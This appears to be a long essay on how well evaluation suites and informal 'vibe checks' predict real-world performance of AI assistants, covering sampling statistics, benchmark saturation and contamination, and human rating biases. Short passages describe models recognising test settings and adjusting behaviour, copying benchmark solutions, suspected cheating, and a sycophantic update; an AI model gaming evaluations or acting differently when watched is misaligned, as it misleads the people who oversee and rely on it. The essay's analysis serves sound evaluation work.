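The same arithmetic applies to vibe checks. Suppose the shortened prompt causes a fault in 2% of sessions, such as ignoring an allergy the user mentioned earlier. Each session has a 98% chance of running without the fault, so a tester who runs 30 sessions has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of missing it. With 200 sessions, that chance falls to about 2%.

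A tester who finds no failures in 30 sessions cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 10%. If the true rate were 9.5%, all 30 sessions would still be clean 5% of the time. For n sessions without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation that drug safety researchers use for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. A tester who skims the replies could miss the forgotten allergy even when it happens.

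A careful tester who recognises a fault on sight has an advantage over an average score, because they need to see the fault only once. A suite that reports only the average has to detect a drop of at most 2 points, which takes nearly 2,000 paired tasks if the old and new prompts' results differ on 10% of them. Teams with a suite can get some of the same advantage by reading the outputs on tasks that the old prompt passed and the new one failed.

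The advantage disappears if the old prompt had the same fault. A tester would need about 1,140 sessions with each version to detect that the fault had become more frequent, rising from 2% to 4% of sessions. Differences in cost or general quality are just as hard to judge from a few tries, because they don't show up in any single session.

*Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (Luu, 2026) shows how a few tries on one task can mislead a tester. Colleagues had recommended "caveman mode", which makes a coding agent write very tersely to save tokens. Luu had an agent speed up a piece of code with and without it. After two runs of each, caveman mode had cut the average cost by 69%, from $40.38 to $12.45. After 50 runs, the saving was 26%. The code it produced was slightly faster on that task, but on two other tasks, Luu's analysis put the chance that caveman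 mode gave better results at 17% and 4%.

These figures hold only if test sessions are independent and resemble real ones. If four engineers run 50 sessions each, each engineer's habits make their own sessions alike. With a correlation of just 0.1 between sessions by the same engineer, the 200 sessions estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 34 independent ones. Testers may also avoid the requests that cause trouble. And if they run a build without the fault, for example because a setting differs on staff accounts, they won't find it however many sessions they run.

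### What a green dashboard shows

Many teams display their suite's results on a dashboard that turns red when a score falls significantly. Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, lists "dashboards with low signal" and scores without confidence intervals among common mistakes. A green dashboard means only that the suite found no drop large enough to stand out from the noise. If two prompts are run on the same 300 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the dashboard will miss a real 3-point drop about 62% of the time. Even if both prompts get the same score, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of 3.6 points to a rise of 3.6.

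Small losses can also add up. If each of ten edits makes the product half a point worse, the suite will probably not flag most of them, although together they make it five points worse. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with the last release, makes such a decline easier to catch.

A suite helps a team tell real regressions from noise, as Anthropic points out, but only when the regressions are large enough for the suite to detect. To make that limit explicit, the team can decide in advance on the largest drop it would accept, then ship only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse. Under this rule, a small suite tends to block a release because it can't rule out a serious loss, whereas an ordinary dashboard stays green because the suite is too imprecise to show a drop. Ruling out a 2-point drop takes nearly 2,000 paired tasks for an 80% chance of approving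 a version that is in fact no worse, again assuming that the two versions' results differ on 10% of tasks.

### Checking many metrics at once

A dashboard with many metrics also produces false alarms. If a team tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level, the chance that at least one raises an alarm when nothing has changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is lower if the metrics move together, but still well above 5%. Engineers who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore alarms, including real ones.

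The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 metrics has to meet a level of 0.25%. This makes real changes harder to detect, and the team needs about 1,640 paired tasks instead of 860 to find a 3-point drop in any one metric. The team can avoid much of this increase by choosing one or two metrics in advance to decide the release, and treating surprises in the others as reasons for a further test.

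Comparing many versions causes the same problem. Six models make 15 pairs, and Mandujano Reyes (2026) found in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that claims about their ranking hold up only when the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. Arawjo describes a developer who must choose among 8 models and 5 prompts using 30 tasks. Even if all 40 combinations had a true pass rate of 70%, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed 26 or more of the tasks (87%), treating the scores as independent. The developer would probably pick that one and later see a lower pass rate. Testing the winner again on fresh tasks gives a fairer estimate.

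### When a few examples are enough

Large failures can be detected without any of this. If the shortened prompt breaks half of all conversations, a tester who tries five has a 97% chance of seeing at least one break. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a single run of each version is usually enough to detect a 10-point change on their 500 tasks.

A few examples can also show that a new version is worse in some respect if the old one almost never failed that way. Suppose the assistant answered in the wrong language once in 10,000 sessions with the old prompt, and a tester sees this twice in ten sessions with the new one. If the rate hadn't changed, the chance of that would be less than one in a million. Wang makes the same point about success, saying that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. But Wang adds that ordinary statistical standards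 apply again after the initial surprise. Two replies in the wrong language are enough to stop the release, but the team would need many more sessions to estimate the failure rate or tell whether a fix has halved it.

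## Whether suite scores have predicted results in real use

A suite can precisely measure the pass rate on its own tasks and still be a poor guide to how a product performs after release. To learn whether scores predict success in real use, researchers have to compare them with results from outside the suite, such as people's ratings, experts' decisions to accept work, or A/B tests. Most published evidence is about how well suites rank different models, with much less about small changes to one product, such as a shortened system prompt.

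### Benchmark scores and human ratings

Some of the most favourable evidence comes from *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues compared four chat models' scores on 160 benchmarks with the opinions of 2,104 paid annotators. The models, all from Meta's Llama 2 family, differ mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each annotator saw a conversation with a Llama model beside one with ChatGPT 3.5 and rated which was better on a seven-point scale. At least three people judged each of 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, on everyday requests such as how to make minestrone soup.

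Scores on most benchmarks correlated strongly with the ratings, meaning that chatbots with higher scores tended to be rated higher. Even parts of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, predicted well which chatbot people would like.

However, models with higher benchmark scores got worse ratings on safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest replies. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break the rules more easily, or that the safety benchmarks are poor. Ratings for language assistance, such as making a sentence friendlier, had no clear relationship with most benchmarks. This is a problem for the team with the chat assistant, because getting the tone of a condolence letter right is the same kind of task.

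All these correlations are based on just four models, so a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. Larger models also tend to be better at most things, so any benchmark score and any rating that both improve with size will correlate. The number of parameters would probably have predicted the ratings about as well as many of the benchmarks did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict people's ratings of the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but the formula had about 150 benchmark scores as inputs and was fitted to only three models, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the result. The study is good evidence that benchmarks can be used to distinguish a very small model from a large one in the same family, but it didn't test whether they can be used to distinguish two models of similar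 ability.

### When people do the task with the model

Benchmarks usually give a model the whole question and grade its answer. In real use, a person decides what to ask, may leave out something important, and then decides whether to believe the reply. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the effect of this difference. They took 396 questions from MMLU and had people answer them by chatting with one of two models. They also tested the models and the people alone, and collected 144,000 answers and 7,336 conversations in all.

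The accuracy of the model alone did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. The two differed significantly in several subjects, including mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. One reason to expect such differences is that people also use their own knowledge. Suppose users would get 60% of the questions right whatever the model told them, and accept its answer on the rest. If the model's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, theirs rises only from 88% to 92%. Users who reject good advice or describe the problem badly would gain even less.

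With only two models, the study can't show how often benchmarks put models in the wrong order for users. It also gave users questions with one right answer each, whereas people bring vaguer problems to a chat assistant. But it suggests a way to improve suites. Chang and colleagues trained a language model on some of the conversations to play the user. On questions it hadn't seen, this training raised the correlation between its estimates and real users' accuracy by more than 0.20. A team could do the same with its own conversations, but it would have to check the simulated user against real users again when their habits changed.

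### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Coding should be the easiest place for a suite to predict usefulness, because a grader can run the program. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model gets a description of a problem in an open-source project and the code from before the fix. Its proposed change, called a patch, succeeds if it passes the project's tests. But in a real project, maintainers also read each patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

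METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, and 265 of them had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It also included 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

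After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. A gap appeared in all three projects. Some rejected patches had bad style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem, so the tests also missed the kind of fault they were supposed to catch.

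The gap would probably be different in a normal workflow. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after comments, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their normal automatic checks. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. An earlier METR comparison, from 2025, covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff judged the code. Its results aren't directly comparable with the later ones because its tasks were much larger. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the later study.

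Test scores that are too high can still rank models correctly, and METR doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers accepted far more of its patches. Smaller differences in score were less informative. Claude Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 and 63 passing patches, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

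A suite can include the maintainers' standards if a team is willing to put in the time. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write the tasks for a benchmark called FrontierCode and define what they would merge. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that its graders accept bad work 81% less often than those of SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. At that rate, a suite of 50 tasks would take one person about a year of work.

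### Why ranking models is easier than judging one change

Suites can rank very different models well and close versions badly because of an effect that statisticians call range restriction. Suppose that a version's score is its real quality plus an error, and that the error is unrelated to the quality. Some of the error is the chance variation that shrinks as a team adds tasks. The rest comes from the mismatch between the suite and real use, as when tests ignore the style of the code, and more tasks of the same kind don't reduce it. The correlation between score and real quality is then

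r = σ_T / √(σ_T² + σ_E²)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of real quality among the versions compared, and σ_E is the standard deviation of the error. If the versions are all of similar quality, σ_T is small and the correlation is low, even though the suite is no less accurate than before. The table shows what happens when σ_E is 5 points and both quantities follow a bell curve.

| Spread of real quality (σ_T) | Correlation between score and quality | Chance of ranking two versions correctly | Average share of a score gap that is real |
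|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.95 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 56% | 4% |

The top row is like a comparison of small and large models from different years. The bottom row is closer to a team's choice among wordings of a prompt, where the suite's ranking is only slightly better than a coin toss. If one wording scores 5 points higher than another, the best guess is that it is really 0.2 points better.

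Published scores show the same pattern. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the coding agent Cursor, lists ten models' scores on the company's own suite, CursorBench, and on a public benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. In the scores from Cursor's runs, the correlation between the two suites is 0.84 across all ten models but only 0.33 among the four that did best on CursorBench. Range restriction would produce such a drop, though four models are too few for a reliable figure, and the comparison is between two suites rather than between a suite and real use.

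The table may understate how well suite scores predict the effects of prompt edits. A model will behave in many of the same ways under two prompts, so much of the mismatch affects both scores equally and cancels out in the comparison. But it won't cancel if the edit changes something the suite doesn't measure, such as the warmth of condolence letters. So the record of comparable past changes that Schultzberg recommends is better evidence for judging an edit than a suite's success at ranking models.

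### Offline gains and live results

The travel site Booking.com had such a record years before chat assistants became popular. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) studied about 150 applications of machine learning on the site. Dozens of teams had built them, and the company had tested them on customers in randomised trials, according to MLOps Community's *Learning from 150 Successful ML-enabled Products at Booking.com*. One of the main lessons was that more accurate models often failed to improve the business result they were meant to affect.

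The data-science publication Daily Dose of DS describes two of the reasons, which Booking.com called value saturation and segment saturation. In value saturation, the existing model has already captured most of the possible gain. If nearly everyone who could be persuaded to book a room already does so, a more accurate recommendation can't add many bookings. Segment saturation occurs when a new model and the old one it is tested against show most customers the same thing. If 95% of customers see no difference, the new model can change the behavior of only the other 5%. Even if the booking rate among that 5% rises by 10 percentage points, the overall rate rises by only half a point, which is hard to detect.

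Both could happen with a chat assistant. If most users ask for things that the assistant already does well, a higher score on hard questions may not affect how many of them come back. But the Booking.com evidence is a limited guide to current products, because its applications were much narrower than a general-purpose assistant. The study also looked only at successful applications, which restricts the range of performance it could compare. Offline performance might have predicted business results better across all the models that the teams tried, including the bad ones.

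Cursor has published one of the fuller recent accounts of how a product team uses its own suite alongside live results. In *Working at the frontier*, an Anthropic marketing page for Claude, a Cursor engineer says staff had noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives several reasons for the mismatch. Public coding benchmarks focus on isolated bug fixes, give unusually complete instructions and mostly check whether the code works. Developers tend to give vague instructions and also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during the session.

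Cursor built CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. A typical request is 390 characters and its solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 characters and 7 to 10 lines in the public benchmarks that the report examines. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after its retries have succeeded, and the agent has to find the cause from the code and logs that include irrelevant warnings. Cursor runs these tasks in a copy of its live product, so differences between the test environment and the real one matter less.

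In March 2026, Cursor announced that it combines this suite with online evaluation. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) reports that the company published a chart of models' CursorBench scores against a measure of quality from live use. Cursor used the chart to argue that its suite agrees with developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders can't check the tasks or the traffic, and Cursor sells a model of its own that appears in the rankings. If developers choose which model to use, the live figures may also reflect differences in who uses each model and for what jobs.

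The chart also compares models rather than changes to one product. Cursor uses A/B tests to evaluate changes, and Heule and Katz describe two of the measures in *Continually improving our agent harness*. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after a set time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. In one experiment, the team tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, which had seemed promising, but dropped it because it made a negligible difference to quality. The case shows that a live test can correct a team's expectations. It doesn't show that the suite was wrong, because Heule and Katz don't say how the change had scored on CursorBench.

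### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A suite that predicts well at first can stop doing so. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified unusually carefully before publishing it in August 2024, having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping the best 500. Most major developers then reported scores on it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, at one point estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty.

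OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

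The other problem was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one fix, including the new line of logic, from only a fragment of the task description. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks that had been in their training data. Two models with the same ability could therefore get different scores because one had been trained on more of the answers.

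Scores kept rising after OpenAI withdrew. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. A model that failed all 82 of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. A model with 97% has failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed what the tests required, but the score doesn't show which. Neither ability would help much with a new bug in private code.

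Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new releases because it is saturated: the best models score close to the maximum. The top three models in its results are 0.8 points apart, a difference of four tasks. Saturation creates the same difficulty as comparing close versions, but the scores are close because the test is too easy, not because the models are alike.

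Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports scores for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The scores show how much a saturated test can obscure differences between models.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
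| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The top six models on the older version score within 4.5 points of each other. On the newer version, the same six are up to 37.6 points apart, and SWE-2, Cognition's own model, falls from first place to fourth. The two versions contain different tasks, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, the older scores alone gave no reason to expect GPT-6 Astra to solve more than twice as many of the harder tasks as SWE-2.

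Replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful doesn't solve the problem for long. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation less than five months later because so many of the tasks were faulty. By then, OpenAI reports, the best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The software company Morph reports that a revised version with 642 tasks came out in September 2026.

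### When the score becomes the goal

Contamination can happen by accident, but developers also work to raise their scores. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score is useful because it usually rises when quality does. When people choose changes for their effect on the score, they also favour changes that raise it without improving quality, and those are often easier to find.

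A product team can do this unintentionally with its own suite. Suppose the shortened prompt fails a test because a condolence letter is too long. An engineer adds a line limiting condolence letters to 150 words, and the test passes. After the team fixes thirty failures this way, the suite's score is excellent, but users who want a eulogy or a letter of apology have gained nothing. Some may be worse off, because the prompt is long again. The team can limit the damage by hiding some tasks from whoever edits the prompt. If the score rises only on the visible tasks, the edits have probably fitted the prompt to those tasks.

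It can be difficult to tell whether a model has really improved or has mainly learned habits that raise its score on one suite. Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on the kind of work Cursor's users do. The score rose by 25.3 points on CursorBench, but by only 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are practically level on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 73.7% and 73.8%, but Composer 2 leads on CursorBench by 61.3% to 48.4%. Composer 2 may really be that much better for Cursor's users, since the company trained it for them. But the same scores would appear if the training had mainly taught it habits that raise CursorBench scores. Results from live use, unlike more runs of the suite, could show which explanation is right.

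Keeping a suite private reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* argues that tasks from Cursor's own sessions avoid contamination entirely. But according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark scores, Cursor noted that Grok 4.5's training data gave it an advantage on a later version of CursorBench. When Claude Fable 5 set a record of 72.9% on the suite, Cursor's staff suspected that it might be cheating and read its transcripts on the hardest tasks. According to Anthropic, they concluded that it had solved those tasks legitimately.

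### When use changes

A suite can also lose value because users start doing other things, even if its tasks stay secret and its scores stay low. Cursor's agent used to make small edits, but developers now give it large rewrites, data analysis and long-running commands. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve changing more than twice as many files and lines of code as those in the first. Scores on the first version would still be valid for small edits, but these are a shrinking part of what users do with the agent.

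Cursor updates the suite regularly for this reason, and by November 2026 it had reached version 4.0, on which the best score was 60.4. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the drop from 72.9 to 60.4 doesn't mean that the best agents got worse. To track progress across versions of the suite, a team has to run at least one older version of its product on the new tasks.

### When a model recognises a test

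Predicting real use from a test score also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both settings. Test tasks often have telltale features, such as unusually tidy instructions or an account with no history, that may change how a model behaves. According to OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2's reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task included the line "Hidden tests will check new behavior". If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, or concentrates on what a grader is likely to check, its score will overstate how well it serves users. A version that recognises tests more often could also score higher than another without being any better in use. A team can make recognition less likely by testing with real requests in a copy of the live product, as Cursor does. It can also compare how the model behaves on stored tasks and on similar requests in live traffic, and treat any consistent difference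 as a reason to trust the score less.

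## How vibe checks work and where they mislead

An evaluation suite's tasks go out of date, and a model may recognise them as a test. People who try the product can ask whatever users are asking this month and notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. But their verdict depends on what they happened to ask, what they expected to find and what they remember.

### What people test and how they judge it

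Olshansky, an engineer who has worked on spam filters and self-driving cars, guesses that 99% of the evaluation of language models in practice is vibe checks. The survey by Itzhak and colleagues also suggests that vibe checks are common, at least among technical people. Its 51 volunteers responded to posts on X and Reddit, and 92% of them used AI tools every day. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what benchmarks miss, they most often chose how well a model fits their work and style.

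The volunteers mostly tested models on tasks from their work, often comparing two models' answers side by side. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). Only 6% of the volunteers were non-technical, so the survey is weak evidence of how most users of a chat assistant would judge it. People who volunteer for a survey about testing models are probably keener on testing them than most.

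To see what such tests look like, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. They used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to find each passage in which someone tried a model on a concrete task and judged the result, then checked the passages by hand. One writer asked for an explanation that used cooking to reach a non-technical audience, and judged the answers by qualities such as how intuitive and methodical they were. The researchers picked the 40 comparisons for variety, so the collection can't show how common any kind of test is.

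Itzhak and colleagues conclude that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. They list seven ways requests vary, such as how much they leave unsaid and how tightly they constrain the answer. They also list eleven things people consider when comparing and judging answers, including tone, the mental effort of reading them and whether the model resists what the user wants.

Two engineers who try the shortened system prompt can therefore disagree for different reasons. They may have made different requests, one for a recipe and the other for a condolence letter, or they may have read the same letter and one found it warm while the other found it gushing. If they report only that the new version is "better" or "worse", nobody can tell which happened.

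### Automating a vibe check

To measure how much these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version of the vibe check. It turns a short description of a user into a profile, which records what the user tends to ask for and how much they care about each quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The "beginner student", for example, is an undergraduate who uses Python for basic data analysis and wants clear, well-explained code. The beginner gives clarity a 5 and fit with their workflow a 2, while the "advanced developer" gives them a 3 and a 5.

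Next, a language model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might phrase them, without changing the programming task. As a control, a second set of rewrites changes the wording but adds nothing about the user. Two models then answer every version of each problem.

In the last step, LLM judges read each pair of answers from the user's point of view and pick a winner on seven qualities. They do this twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, the judges' verdicts, weighted by the user's profile, decide the winner.

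The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company, on 100 short Python problems.

| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner, GPT-5.1 went from losing almost every comparison to winning about three-quarters of them. Rewording alone doesn't explain this, since the neutral rewrites barely changed the result. After reading some of the answers, Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 tends to go straight to the solution, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor, even when not asked to. A judge standing in for a beginner prefers the explanation. When the user asks for one in the prompt, GPT-5.1 presumably supplies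 it too. A team that tested only with bare questions might choose the wrong model for beginners who say what they need.

It isn't clear whether real beginners would agree with the judges. Six graduate students compared answers to 24 original prompts and 8 personalised ones. On the original prompts, they agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the LLM judges 89%. On the personalised prompts, they agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the judges 50%. The students said the task was exhausting, they sometimes skimmed long answers, and they found it hard to judge on behalf of a user with different needs. So the human checks supported the judges on the original prompts but were inconclusive on the personalised ones, where the main effect lies. The students also compared other pairs of models, not GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B.

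The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were two of the three judges, although leaving out their votes changed the beginner's figures only to 7% and 72%. When a different model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the personalised prompts and GPT-5.1 was no longer a judge, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose from 4% to 40%. The preference still moved in the same direction but didn't reverse.

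The evidence about how people judge is firmer. All four users share the same original prompts, so only the judges' criteria differ in that column, yet GPT-5.1's win rate ranges from 1% to 91%. Against GPT-4o, it won 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer, and the students checked some comparisons from that pair. If a tester reports that one version is better, the team needs to know what kind of user the tester had in mind.

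### What informal judgement can catch

Someone trying a product can notice a fault before knowing what to call it. Anthropic's staff probably didn't start with a test for whether Claude Code tells people to go to sleep, but users could tell at once that the behavior was annoying.

Tone is especially hard to specify in advance. Most people would notice from the first paragraph if a condolence letter sounded like it came from an insurance company. To write a grader that catches this, the team would have to explain what makes a letter sound that way, and the grader would probably still miss letters that fail in slightly different ways.

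Some faults appear only over a long session. Suppose the shortened prompt makes the assistant end every reply by offering to do something else. One such offer is polite, but the habit is tiresome by the twentieth message, and a suite of single questions can't detect that. Friction of this kind often came up in the comparisons that Itzhak and colleagues collected, in complaints that a model ignored constraints or was hard to steer. The final output may still be fine in such cases, because the user kept correcting the model.

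Finding these faults takes time. Olshansky quotes Willison as needing a few weeks of work with a model to get a good sense of its strengths and weaknesses, which greatly limits how many models one person can judge. An hour with the new prompt may be enough to notice that its letters are cold, but not that it becomes repetitive over a long project.

### Expert testing and dogfooding

Companies have turned this kind of judgement into two regular practices, expert testing and dogfooding. At OpenAI, experienced model designers try each candidate model before release. They know the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. They look for problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, and ask whether replies feel helpful and respectful. OpenAI says this also takes "judgment and taste". Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update, some of these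 testers felt that it was slightly off.

Experts can aim their questions at the likely weak points. For the shortened prompt, they could go through the deleted lines and try to provoke the behaviour each was meant to prevent. If one line barred the assistant from guessing at the dose of a medicine, a tester would ask about doses in several ways, including in the middle of a conversation about something else. But a tester who knows which lines were deleted also knows what to look for, and may see a decline in replies that are no worse than before.

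Dogfooding tests the new version in far more conversations. If 50 employees each have ten conversations a day with it, they will have about 5,000 in two working weeks. They use it for work they need to finish, so they notice when it slows them down, and they can show the engineers the conversation where it happened. They will find some rare faults that no tester would hit in an afternoon, though conversations with the same person are less informative than the same number with different people.

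However, staff are unusual users. They know how to phrase a request and which features to avoid, and few will ask for help with a condolence letter on a work account. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that leading AI companies are partly blind to ordinary use because many of their employees rely on cleverly written prompts or more capable versions of the model. A team could partly compensate by asking staff to use the assistant at home with a new account and default settings, or by giving it to their relatives.

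### Putting a number on a vibe

If a tester says the new version "feels colder", colleagues can't check the claim until someone says what "colder" means. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find such differences automatically and measure them. It defines a vibe as a scale along which two texts can differ, such as from formal to friendly.

In their system, GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers from two models and proposes scales on which they differ. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. The system drops a scale if the two judges agree little more than they would by chance, or if neither of the models being compared is consistently higher on it. It then looks for new scales in the pairs where the remaining ones fail to show which model wrote which answer.

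Dunlap and colleagues used it to study why Meta's Llama 3 70B was about as popular as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better than Llama on benchmarks such as MMLU. The researchers found that Llama was funnier, gave more examples, used more formatting and commented less on ethics, and that voters tended to like all of these traits.

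With such scales, a simple statistical model could identify which answer came from which AI model 80% of the time, but it predicted which answer people preferred only 61% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Ten common traits that GPT-4o had listed in advance predicted preferences about as well.

The link between a trait and votes also depended on the request. Answers with humour or emotional expression tended to get more votes on writing tasks and fewer on science and coding, where careful reasoning mattered most. These are only correlations, and people may sometimes have preferred a livelier answer because it was also right.

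In another test, Dunlap and colleagues compared the system's findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers by ChatGPT and by humans. The system found most of the differences the people had noticed, but missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts. A team could run a system like this on answers from the old and new prompts to learn whether the letters have become more formal. The team would still need people to spot invented facts and decide whether formal letters are worse.

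### Expectations and labels

Testers usually know which version is new, and they have often heard that it is better. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues tested how such expectations affect people's opinions in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026). They recruited 162 people online and gave each person one of six GPT or Claude models to use on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Everyone first read a page introducing the model, but for two-thirds of them the page described a better or worse model than the one they would use. Someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5, or the reverse.

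Before the three tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. The gap shrank after the tasks but did not disappear. The quality of the finished work, however, depended on the actual model, not on the description. GPT-5 graded the work, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human raters' grades.

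People who had read inflated descriptions of the model lowered their ratings as they worked, and people who had read understated ones raised theirs. The change depended on whether the model had met their expectations, not on how good their work was. Hype can therefore harm a new version as well as help it. If the team announces the shortened prompt as a big improvement, it may get enthusiastic first impressions and then disappointment, even though the replies stay the same.

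Morabito and colleagues suggest that the votes behind public leaderboards have the same problem. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, while their participants knew what they were supposedly using.

People can even feel helped by a system that does nothing. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles with a sham AI that supposedly adapted to them. They made no fewer errors but believed afterwards that it had helped. A warning may not be enough to prevent this. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people kept high expectations of a sham AI even after the researchers told them it would make their performance worse.

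A label can also change how people judge a text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers picked which of two literary passages better matched a style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time when neither had a label, and 61.5% of the time when the researchers falsely labeled it as human-written. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found that people preferred text labeled "Human Generated", even when the label was wrong. But in *Know Your Author* (2026), labels did not reliably change ratings of short stories. All of these labels were about human or AI authorship, so a label such as "new prompt" could have a weaker or stronger effect.

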